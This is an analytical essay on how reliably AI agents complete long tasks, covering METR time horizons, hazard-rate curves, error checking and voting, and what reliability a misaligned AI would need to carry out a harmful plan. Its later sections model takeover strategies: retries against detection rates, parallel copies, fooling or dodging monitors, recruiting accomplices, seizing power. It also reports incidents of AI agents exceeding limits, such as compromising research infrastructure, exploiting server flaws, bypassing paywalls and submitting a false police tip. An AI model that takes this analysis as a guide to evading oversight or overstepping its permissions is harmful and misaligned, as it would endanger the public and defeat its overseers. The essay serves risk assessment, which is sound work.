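Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for people and for every model he tested. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Ord changed his mind on 4 February because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a formula with an extra number always fits at least as well as one without it.

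The difference is large for plans much longer than the horizon. A 400-hour task is ten times as long as a 40-hour horizon. When *k* is 0.6, (400/40)^0.6 is about 3.98, and 2^(−3.98) is about 6%. The table gives the results for the same 40-hour horizon and three values of *k*:

| | *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | *k* = 0.6 (many AI models) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 4-hour task | 93% | 84% | 74% |
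| Success on a 40-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.5 seconds |

A sceptic who assumes a constant hazard rate would therefore underestimate the agent's chance of completing the 400-hour task by a factor of about 65. But a lower *k* also makes the agent less reliable on short tasks. At *k* = 0.6, it fails one four-hour task in six, and its success rate is below 99% even on a five-minute task. A low *k* makes an AI more dangerous if its plan needs one long task to succeed occasionally, but not if it needs many short tasks to succeed almost always.

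If the hazard rate does fall during a task, early progress is also informative. At *k* = 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was after one hour. An agent that has got through the first 40 hours has a 70% chance of getting through the next 40. That chance would be 50% with a constant hazard rate and 82% at the human *k* of 0.37.

Hamilton found no clear link between *k* and how capable a model was. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task, which stretches the curve to the right without changing its shape. If that continued and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, raising success rates from 50% to 99% on tasks of a given length would take about six doublings, or 22 months, with a constant hazard. At *k* = 0.6, it would take about ten doublings, or roughly three years.

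Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a *k* more like a person's, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average. Its *k* was instead much like other models', though its overall hazard rate was close to the human one. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain it.

### Why falling hazard may come from the mix of tasks

METR scores each run only as a pass or a fail at the end, so the results don't show when an agent failed. Hamilton and Ord therefore infer how the hazard changes during a task by comparing success rates on short and long tasks.

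Comparing success rates on METR's short and long tasks doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Hamilton warns that a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans are so closely linked in the data that he can't separate them. Success rates also don't show how far into a task an agent got before it failed.

A mixture of easy and impossible tasks can also produce a falling hazard rate by itself. METR reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

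Suppose the same thirds applied at every length, and the middle third had a constant hazard with a half-life of 40 hours. The agent would then succeed on half of all 40-hour tasks, passing the easy third and half of the middle third. On 400-hour tasks it would still pass the easy third, so its success rate would be 33%, which is higher than the curve for people. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would show the hazard falling sharply with length, although the hazard within each task stayed constant. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and a larger share of them must become impossible as they get longer. But the example shows that a *k* below 1 doesn't prove that agents settle into a task or correct their early mistakes.

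Other AIs besides GPT-5 show this mixture. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked sets of runs in which one AI tried the same task several times. They report that in 83% of the sets, the runs either all passed or all failed. If the runs had been independent, that should have happened in about 60% of the sets.

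Retries help less when an AI's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed 88% of the time. But suppose, following METR's division into thirds, that an AI always succeeds at one third of tasks, never succeeds at another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Then three attempts would succeed 63% of the time, and unlimited attempts only 67%. An AI that failed at a crucial step of a plan might keep failing at it. But if it could choose a plan made only of steps it was good at, it could do far better than we would predict from its average success rate.

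### Rival curves

METR's curve, the logistic, fits the data about as well as Hamilton's. He compared the two on 14 language models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. The curves give nearly the same results between about 20% and 80% success, where most of the evidence is, but very different results outside that range.

The gap is easy to see if we give both curves a 40-hour horizon and the same slope at that point, which requires a β of about 0.83 in METR's formula when *k* is 0.6:

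| | Weibull curve | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Length completed 80% of the time | 6 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 6% | 13% |
| Success on a 4,000-hour task | 0.002% | 2% |

A 4,000-hour task is about two years of full-time work for one person. An agent would succeed at it about once in 59,000 attempts on one curve and once in 47 on the other, and we can't tell from METR's data which is closer to the truth. When Ord compared the curves fitted to real models, the 99% horizon from the Weibull curve was a twentieth as long as the one from the logistic curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems a more plausible description of how agents fail, but he thinks it is safer to conclude that nobody knows the 99% horizon.

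More data could tell the curves apart at very low failure rates, but Hamilton estimates that this would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few faulty tasks would distort it. If errors made three of the 228 tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score below 99%.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort the estimates for hard ones. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry took the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This improved the results, but the estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so it has to slope more gently to fit the few that happen, which raises the estimate for long tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that a curve with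 only two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy and hard ends separately.

Barry also fitted a range of other reasonable curves to the Opus 4.6 results. The longest estimate of its 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the shortest, and the estimates of its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. The variation in the 50% estimates is small compared with METR's reported range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the choice of curve isn't the main source of uncertainty about that horizon. The choice matters more when people extend the curve to much longer tasks or much higher reliability, as the sceptic's argument requires.

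The same difficulty appears in other tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with an exponential one like Ord's, using a collection of math problems solved by programming. Both curves ranked the AI models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats a horizon as a summary of a model's performance on one set of problems, and doesn't claim that either curve explains how the model's reasoning fails.

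The trend over time has a similar weakness. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR's January set included 31 tasks that it thought would take humans eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The evidence is therefore weakest for long tasks, which are the ones that matter for a dangerous plan.

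Results can be odd when there are few tasks of a given length. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) noticed an example in the first set of results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because failing every task of two to four hours lowered the whole curve. A different handful of tasks could have given a noticeably different horizon. Barry found that dropping the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on five long public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of them.

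The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated length the most for the tasks that look longest, just as planners have probably underestimated the cost of the plan that looks cheapest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

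METR's method can also make tasks look too short, because it leaves out the people who failed. If three people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time is the fastest person's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were too long or too short by the usual difference between people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

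The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task were twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors varied with task length. For example, METR might have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

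Nguyen and Fithian found another problem that does change with task length. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI from which of 26 AIs could do it, then compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but 30-minute tasks were hardly harder than two-minute tasks. An AI whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

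If we read METR's results as a survival curve, the flat stretch would mean that agents almost never fail between the second and thirtieth minutes of a task. It seems more likely that METR happened to choose some hard two-minute tasks and some easy half-hour ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may be more flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than a day, where nobody has checked. A calculation for a 400-hour plan has to assume that there are no such stretches.

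People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a 50% success rate isn't always low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an agent's success rate with that of METR's human testers at each task length, and finds that AI has improved much faster by this measure. If the human *k* of 0.37 is right, people's success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent that matches them on one-day tasks could still be well behind on month-long tasks.

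Cotra doubts that a time horizon means much beyond a few weeks, because very few jobs are a single piece of work that long. Ten people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a team can divide a month-long software project, and a project that takes years almost always needs dividing. If AI agents could divide work well enough, agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

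## Long AI work with and without a check on each step

Some jobs are far easier to divide into separate steps than a six-month software project. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a puzzle into more than a million moves and gave each move to a separate AI agent. They used a small, cheap language model that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so the serial formula gives it almost no chance of getting every move right. But the agents solved the puzzle without error.

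Without help, much stronger agents still fail to finish about half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The difference seems to depend less on the length of the work than on how easy each step is to check.

### A million moves without a mistake

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, because *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and the 20 disks in this experiment take 1,048,575. A language model writing out the whole solution by itself usually succeeds with up to five or six disks, but its success rate soon drops to zero with more.

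Meyerson and colleagues asked each agent for only one move. The agent received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent. Several agents worked on each move independently, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other.

The system also threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten very long replies was wrong, because long reasoning about an easy move is usually muddled.

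Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The table uses this formula to find the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right:

| Lead needed to win the vote | One vote in 1,000 is wrong | One vote in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
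| 1 (no real vote) | almost zero | almost zero |
| 2 | 35% | almost zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead one vote larger makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely. A plan a thousand times longer would therefore need only one more vote in the required lead at each step.

Voting helps only if the agents make different mistakes. If 60% of votes on a difficult move went to the same wrong answer, a vote that ends when one answer leads by three would choose that answer 77% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict until the researchers discarded suspicious replies. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

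The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. An agent needs to know only where the 20 disks are, and the model's error rate hardly changed as the puzzle grew. Correct agents all give the same answer, so their votes are easy to count. By contrast, two good managers might suggest quite different next steps for a company, and it could take a year to find out which was better.

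Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether they can work out what to do. They showed that a small error rate at each step needn't ruin a very long serial plan if somebody can divide the plan into steps like these. Their experiment doesn't show whether an AI could divide the plan this way.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, required devising an approach as well as carrying it out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

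Without such a check, nobody could trust an argument that long. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all 17 million lines were free of such errors would be about one in 24 million.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. They also ran the proof through several checking programs that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of those programs come with mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

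Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 files also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that too. It had more than 99% fewer lines, so the original line count was a poor measure of how much the proof needed.

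Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through this work, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the search with an easier version of the problem, then moved it to a setting that offered a chance to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial.

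Alpöge's guidance mattered because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. Similarly, a player can make a million legal moves in the Towers of Hanoi and end up back at the start. People also had to check that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Other long proofs from the same autumn fared worse. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results from an internal model, most of them produced from a single prompt. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others that day. In November, around the time of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written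 draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres says readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours.

These cases illustrate how one wrong step can spoil later work if nobody checks the step first. They aren't a controlled comparison, because the arguments and the people behind them differed.

### How much repair helps

An agent that gets each step wrong 1% of the time will make ten errors on average over 1,000 steps, so the serial formula gives it a 0.004% chance of success. If it catches and fixes 95% of its errors, an average of 0.5 errors remain. Each step then has a 0.05% chance of leaving an uncorrected error, so the whole plan's chance of success is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%.

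| Share of errors the agent catches and fixes | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Length still matters in this calculation, because a plan ten times longer needs a tenth as many uncaught errors per step to have the same chance of success. A second check can reduce uncaught errors by more than that. If it also catches 95% of errors, independently of the first, only one error in 400 gets through and the agent completes the 1,000-step plan 98% of the time. A second copy of the same model would probably help less, because it would tend to miss the same errors.

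An agent also needs to check its work often. Suppose it catches every error, but only when it checks, and then has to redo everything since the last check. The table shows how many steps it takes on average to complete the 1,000-step plan:

| When the agent checks | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| After every step | 1,010 |
| Every 10 steps | 1,106 |
| Every 100 steps | 2,732 |
| Only at the end | 23 million |

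If two equally skilled agents follow the same plan and each step takes a minute, the agent that checks every step finishes in about 17 hours, while the one that checks only at the end needs 44 years.

These calculations assume that one error doesn't make the next more likely, but Sinha and colleagues found that it can. They had language models keep a running total over many turns, and they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got the next step wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but it mostly disappeared in models that reasoned before answering.

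The leading agents of 2026 reason in this way, so they are probably less prone to the effect. But keeping a running total is very different from running a week-long project. After a mistake in a project, an agent may keep building on a false belief even if it makes no new arithmetic errors.

Errors can accumulate quickly when each one makes later errors more likely. Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of error per step, and each error in its record raises that chance by one percentage point. After 100 steps it will have made 1.7 errors on average, compared with one if the chance had stayed at 1%. After 300 steps it will have made about 19, compared with three.

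The remedy may be to remove a mistake from the record as well as correct it. Meyerson and colleagues' system did this automatically, because each agent saw only the position that had won the previous vote. An agent that keeps its old mistakes in view might have a higher error rate even after fixing them. If the rate rose from 1% to 2% per step, and 95% of errors were still caught, the chance of completing 1,000 steps would fall from 61% to 37%.

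### Research tasks at OpenAI

Most work has nothing like Lean to check it. OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents: OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) in September and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. The Rundown AI gives the November report's figures for how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in:

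| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents clearly got more useful between March and October, but the table doesn't show how much more capable they became. The mix of tasks changed over that time, and researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. The measurements are also rough, because in the September report an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

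In October, the success rate fell only from 46% to 35% when task length doubled from three hours to six. With a constant hazard rate it would have fallen to about 21% (0.46²), because the agent would have had a 46% chance of getting through each three-hour half. Fitting Hamilton's curve to these two rates gives a *k* of about 0.44, close to the 0.37 he found for people. That isn't strong evidence, because it rests on only two points and the researchers may have delegated only the long tasks that suited an agent.

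The kind of work mattered much more than this doubling of length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Feedback may explain part of this gap. A training run produces a steady stream of measurements, so an agent monitoring one can soon see when something has gone wrong. But engineers can also run inference code and time it, so the agents had some feedback there too. The coding tasks may have been harder or longer. A change to inference code might also pass a quick test and then fail when thousands of machines use it at once.

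People still did much of the checking. In its September report, OpenAI says that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, and both reports counted tasks the same way, agents succeeded at more than 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks when we include the ones where somebody helped. Many of the tasks that agents couldn't finish alone may therefore have needed only a correction or two.

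Anthropic instead measures how much work its AI "leads", meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Some of the ratings behind this figure came from Claude itself. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

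An AI with a secret plan couldn't ask its developers for this sort of help, so the rates without intervention are the better guide to its chances of success, at least for work as hard to check as research.

### Naam's comparison with METR

Naam argues against forecasts based on METR's time horizons by comparing the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September by converting their scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's measure. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google DeepMind's. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google DeepMind.

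Naam found smaller ratios when he compared estimates for the same models, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These are still very large, but they depend heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate.

A small share of impossible tasks can greatly reduce an agent's 80% horizon. Some tasks can't succeed, however short they are, because the instructions are wrong or the data don't exist. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon at 50% success and follows METR's curve with a β of 1, so that its 80% horizon is ten hours if every task is possible. If 15% of its tasks are impossible, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to two and a half hours. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to half an hour. If 20% or more are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% success at any task length.

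The curve through OpenAI's October figures shows the same problem. It reaches 80% success at about ten minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, but it reaches 50% at a little over two hours, about 17 times shorter than METR's 40-hour horizon. That gap is still big, though much smaller than a factor of 133.

Differences between the tests could explain some of the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to each task, while an OpenAI researcher may already know the software, so the same work could count as more hours in METR's tests. The October figures also leave out any success that needed human help. Naam acknowledges the objections that his index may be the wrong one, that some tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacked, may be far ahead.

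Naam is probably right that METR's horizons overstate how long agents can work unaided on ordinary research. Real research often lacks the full instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. His comparison doesn't show that agents would do as badly on other long work that is easy to check.

### Judgement and real office work

METR has started to test work that a program can't score. In its November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

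The first result is hard to judge without knowing how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful, since researchers also discard most of their own ideas. But it fits the complaints of OpenAI researchers, who told the company that its agents had poor research judgement and produced "AI slop".

Newsroom America suggests that training is one reason for the weakness. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can mark thousands of answers. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. So when a job lacks quick feedback, the agent has less help while doing it and has probably had less practice at it.

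The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that AI benchmarks usually consist of easily graded tasks and that developers sometimes train their models specifically for those tests. Epoch's staff therefore judged the models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average.

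In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

An AI's work can average 82% and still fall short of the standard every time. If a report has to meet ten criteria and the AI has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, the report will meet all ten only 14% of the time. A report that falls short might still be very useful to a person who could fix the last one or two faults.

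Hong also found that the models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with these faults can have plenty of time to try again and still hand in its first draft because it rates the draft as good. Lean prevents this in mathematics by returning an error message for a wrong proof, however highly the model rates it.

### Which plans give quick feedback

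The million-move puzzle is the best evidence that checking can matter more than length, because the same model on the same puzzle would almost certainly have failed without the votes. The evidence from real work is weaker. Companies can most easily train agents on jobs that are easy to check, so agents might do better on those jobs even without the checks. OpenAI's results on inference code also show that work can go badly even when some tests are available.

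Still, a plan's length by itself tells us little about whether an AI will fail. Where an agent can check each small step and redo it, extra length mostly adds cost. Where it can't, agents often fail at tasks that would take a person an afternoon. The parts of a harmful plan would vary a lot in this respect:

| Part of a plan | When the agent learns whether it worked | What a failed attempt costs |
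|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Seconds or minutes | Almost nothing |
| Breaking into a computer system | Often minutes | It may alert the defenders |
| Earning money online | Days or weeks | Some money and time |
| Running a laboratory experiment | Days or months | Materials, and perhaps a supplier's suspicion |
| Recruiting a secret ally | Months, or never | It may expose the plan |
| Seizing power | Hours or days | It probably ends the plan |

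The sceptic's argument is weakest for the work near the top of the table. An agent can practise on its own copy of a program any number of times without anyone else seeing the failures. Trying to break into a system also gives fairly clear feedback. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

Further down the table, the plan depends more on people. An official who agrees to help may be sincere, frightened or already talking to the police, and might send the same friendly message in each case. An AI could check by asking for small favours first, as human recruiters do. But somebody who does ten small favours may still refuse the eleventh, so these checks give the AI only part of the information it needs.

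Defenders can also give an intruder misleading feedback. Security teams sometimes set up a fake server, called a honeypot, that looks valuable and is easy to enter. An agent that broke into one would appear to be succeeding while the defenders recorded what it did. A mathematician checking a proof in Lean doesn't face this problem, because Lean's result doesn't depend on who submits the proof. An agent working against people has to check whether each step worked and also consider whether someone faked the signs of success.

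## How much reliability a dangerous AI would need

An AI that can't tell whether a human accomplice is loyal has a serious problem if its whole plan depends on that person. The problem shrinks if the AI can approach somebody else after a refusal, and it disappears if the AI can do the harm alone. The reliability it would need therefore depends on how it goes about causing harm, and a long plan in which every step has to work is only one way:

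| Course | Human example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| One long plan | Capturing every bridge on the road to Arnhem | Every step |
| Many attempts | Decades of plots against one dictator | One attempt, before somebody stops the rest |
| Gradual gains | A company that buys up its rivals over twenty years | More gains than losses |
| A short act | A bank clerk who wires the reserves abroad one afternoon | One or two steps, given the right access |

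### One long plan

The serial formula also works backwards. For a plan of *n* steps to succeed with probability *s*, each step has to succeed with probability *s*^(1/*n*):

| Chance that the whole plan succeeds | Needed per step, 100 steps | Needed per step, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.5% | 99.54% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 99.77% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 99.93% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Sceptics tend to ask how reliable an AI would need to be for an even chance of completing its plan, which is 99.3% per step over 100 steps and 99.93% over 1,000. A cautious AI might want odds like that before starting. The people at risk would worry at much lower odds, just as most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. An AI that gets one step in 22 wrong has a 1% chance of completing a 100-step plan.

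These success rates are measured after the agent corrects its errors, so an agent that initially gets 1% of steps wrong would still have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps if it fixed 93% of those errors.

Anthropic's published threat models don't require one AI to carry out a whole plan like this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of an AI's actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. An AI could contribute by doing one harmful thing and leaving the rest to people or other AIs. The news site SOFX lists eight pathways from a later Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in one of them a model plants a weakness that a future model could use. This shortens each model's share of the plan, but the plan still fails if any step fails. The future model has to find the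 weakness and try to use it, and nobody can have fixed it in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also relies on what the company's models can't do. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful work without anybody noticing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

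### Many attempts, of which one is enough

A burglar who tries every door in town needs only one to be unlocked. The risk is that somebody sees a failed try and calls the police. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* (the detection rate) of leading somebody to stop all further attempts. The agent can succeed at once, with probability *p*. Or it can fail unnoticed, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which puts it back where it started. If *S* is its chance of succeeding eventually, then

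*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

and solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Eventual success if each attempt has a 1% chance | Eventual success if each attempt has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

An agent that fails 99 times in 100 still has about an even chance of eventually succeeding if people miss 99 of every 100 failures and stop it when they notice one. It would make about 50 attempts on average before it succeeded or somebody stopped it. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that people notice a failure, the odds of eventual success are roughly *p* to *d* when both are small. Doubling the agent's success rate per attempt therefore helps it about as much as halving the detection rate.

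The formula assumes that *p* and *d* are constant, that attempts are independent, that detection immediately ends all further attempts, and that the agent has unlimited time and money. In practice, *p* might rise as the agent learns from its failures, and *d* might rise as defenders learn from near misses. Detection might stop only one copy of the agent while others continue.

Few estimates of *d* have been published. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarises METR's assessment of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR thought the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, copies that run without the company's permission. The companies' monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios. At a detection rate of 80%, an agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt would eventually succeed 1.2%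 of the time, so repeated attempts would barely improve its chances. But a monitor may do worse on behaviour that nobody thought to include in a test.

### Copies that fail together

Software is easy to copy, so an AI might make its attempts all at once. One hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But if the copies all have the same blind spot, a hundred of them may do little better than one. Suppose an approach either can't work at all or gives every copy the same independent chance. Each row of the table has the same average success rate of 1% per attempt:

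| Chance that the approach can work | Success rate of each copy if it can | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 63% |
| 50% | 2% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

Real agents probably fall somewhere in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's tests, repeated runs on the same task usually either all passed or all failed, which suggests that copies share many weaknesses. Using models from several companies might not help much, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become highly similar as the models get larger and more capable.

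Similarity between copies also helps defenders, because a developer can test some copies to find out what the others would do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the same sort of hacking exercise in 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If each run has a nine in 43 chance of this, a tester would miss the problem 79% of the time with one run, but only about 10% of the time with ten.

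Rare behaviour is harder to find by testing. If a model does something dangerous in one run in 10,000, a test of 43 runs will miss it more than 99% of the time, but a company that runs the model a million times a day can expect about 100 cases daily. For behaviour that rare, a developer has to rely on noticing it once the model is in use.

### How long a failed attempt can go unnoticed

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which lists cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it shouldn't have. For example, Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, and that most of the cases happened because Claude worked around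 an obstacle instead of stopping.

The false police tip is the most useful of these cases for thinking about detection. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a form hinting that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other things, but not submitting forms. The tip is poor evidence that the model wanted to mislead detectives, since a careless model told to invent tasks could do the same.

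The Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. (Anthropic told them 81 days after the tip.) The website had already marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it didn't alert anybody that an AI was filling in police forms, so it did nothing to prevent another attempt. In the formula, a failure like this counts as undetected until somebody acts on it.

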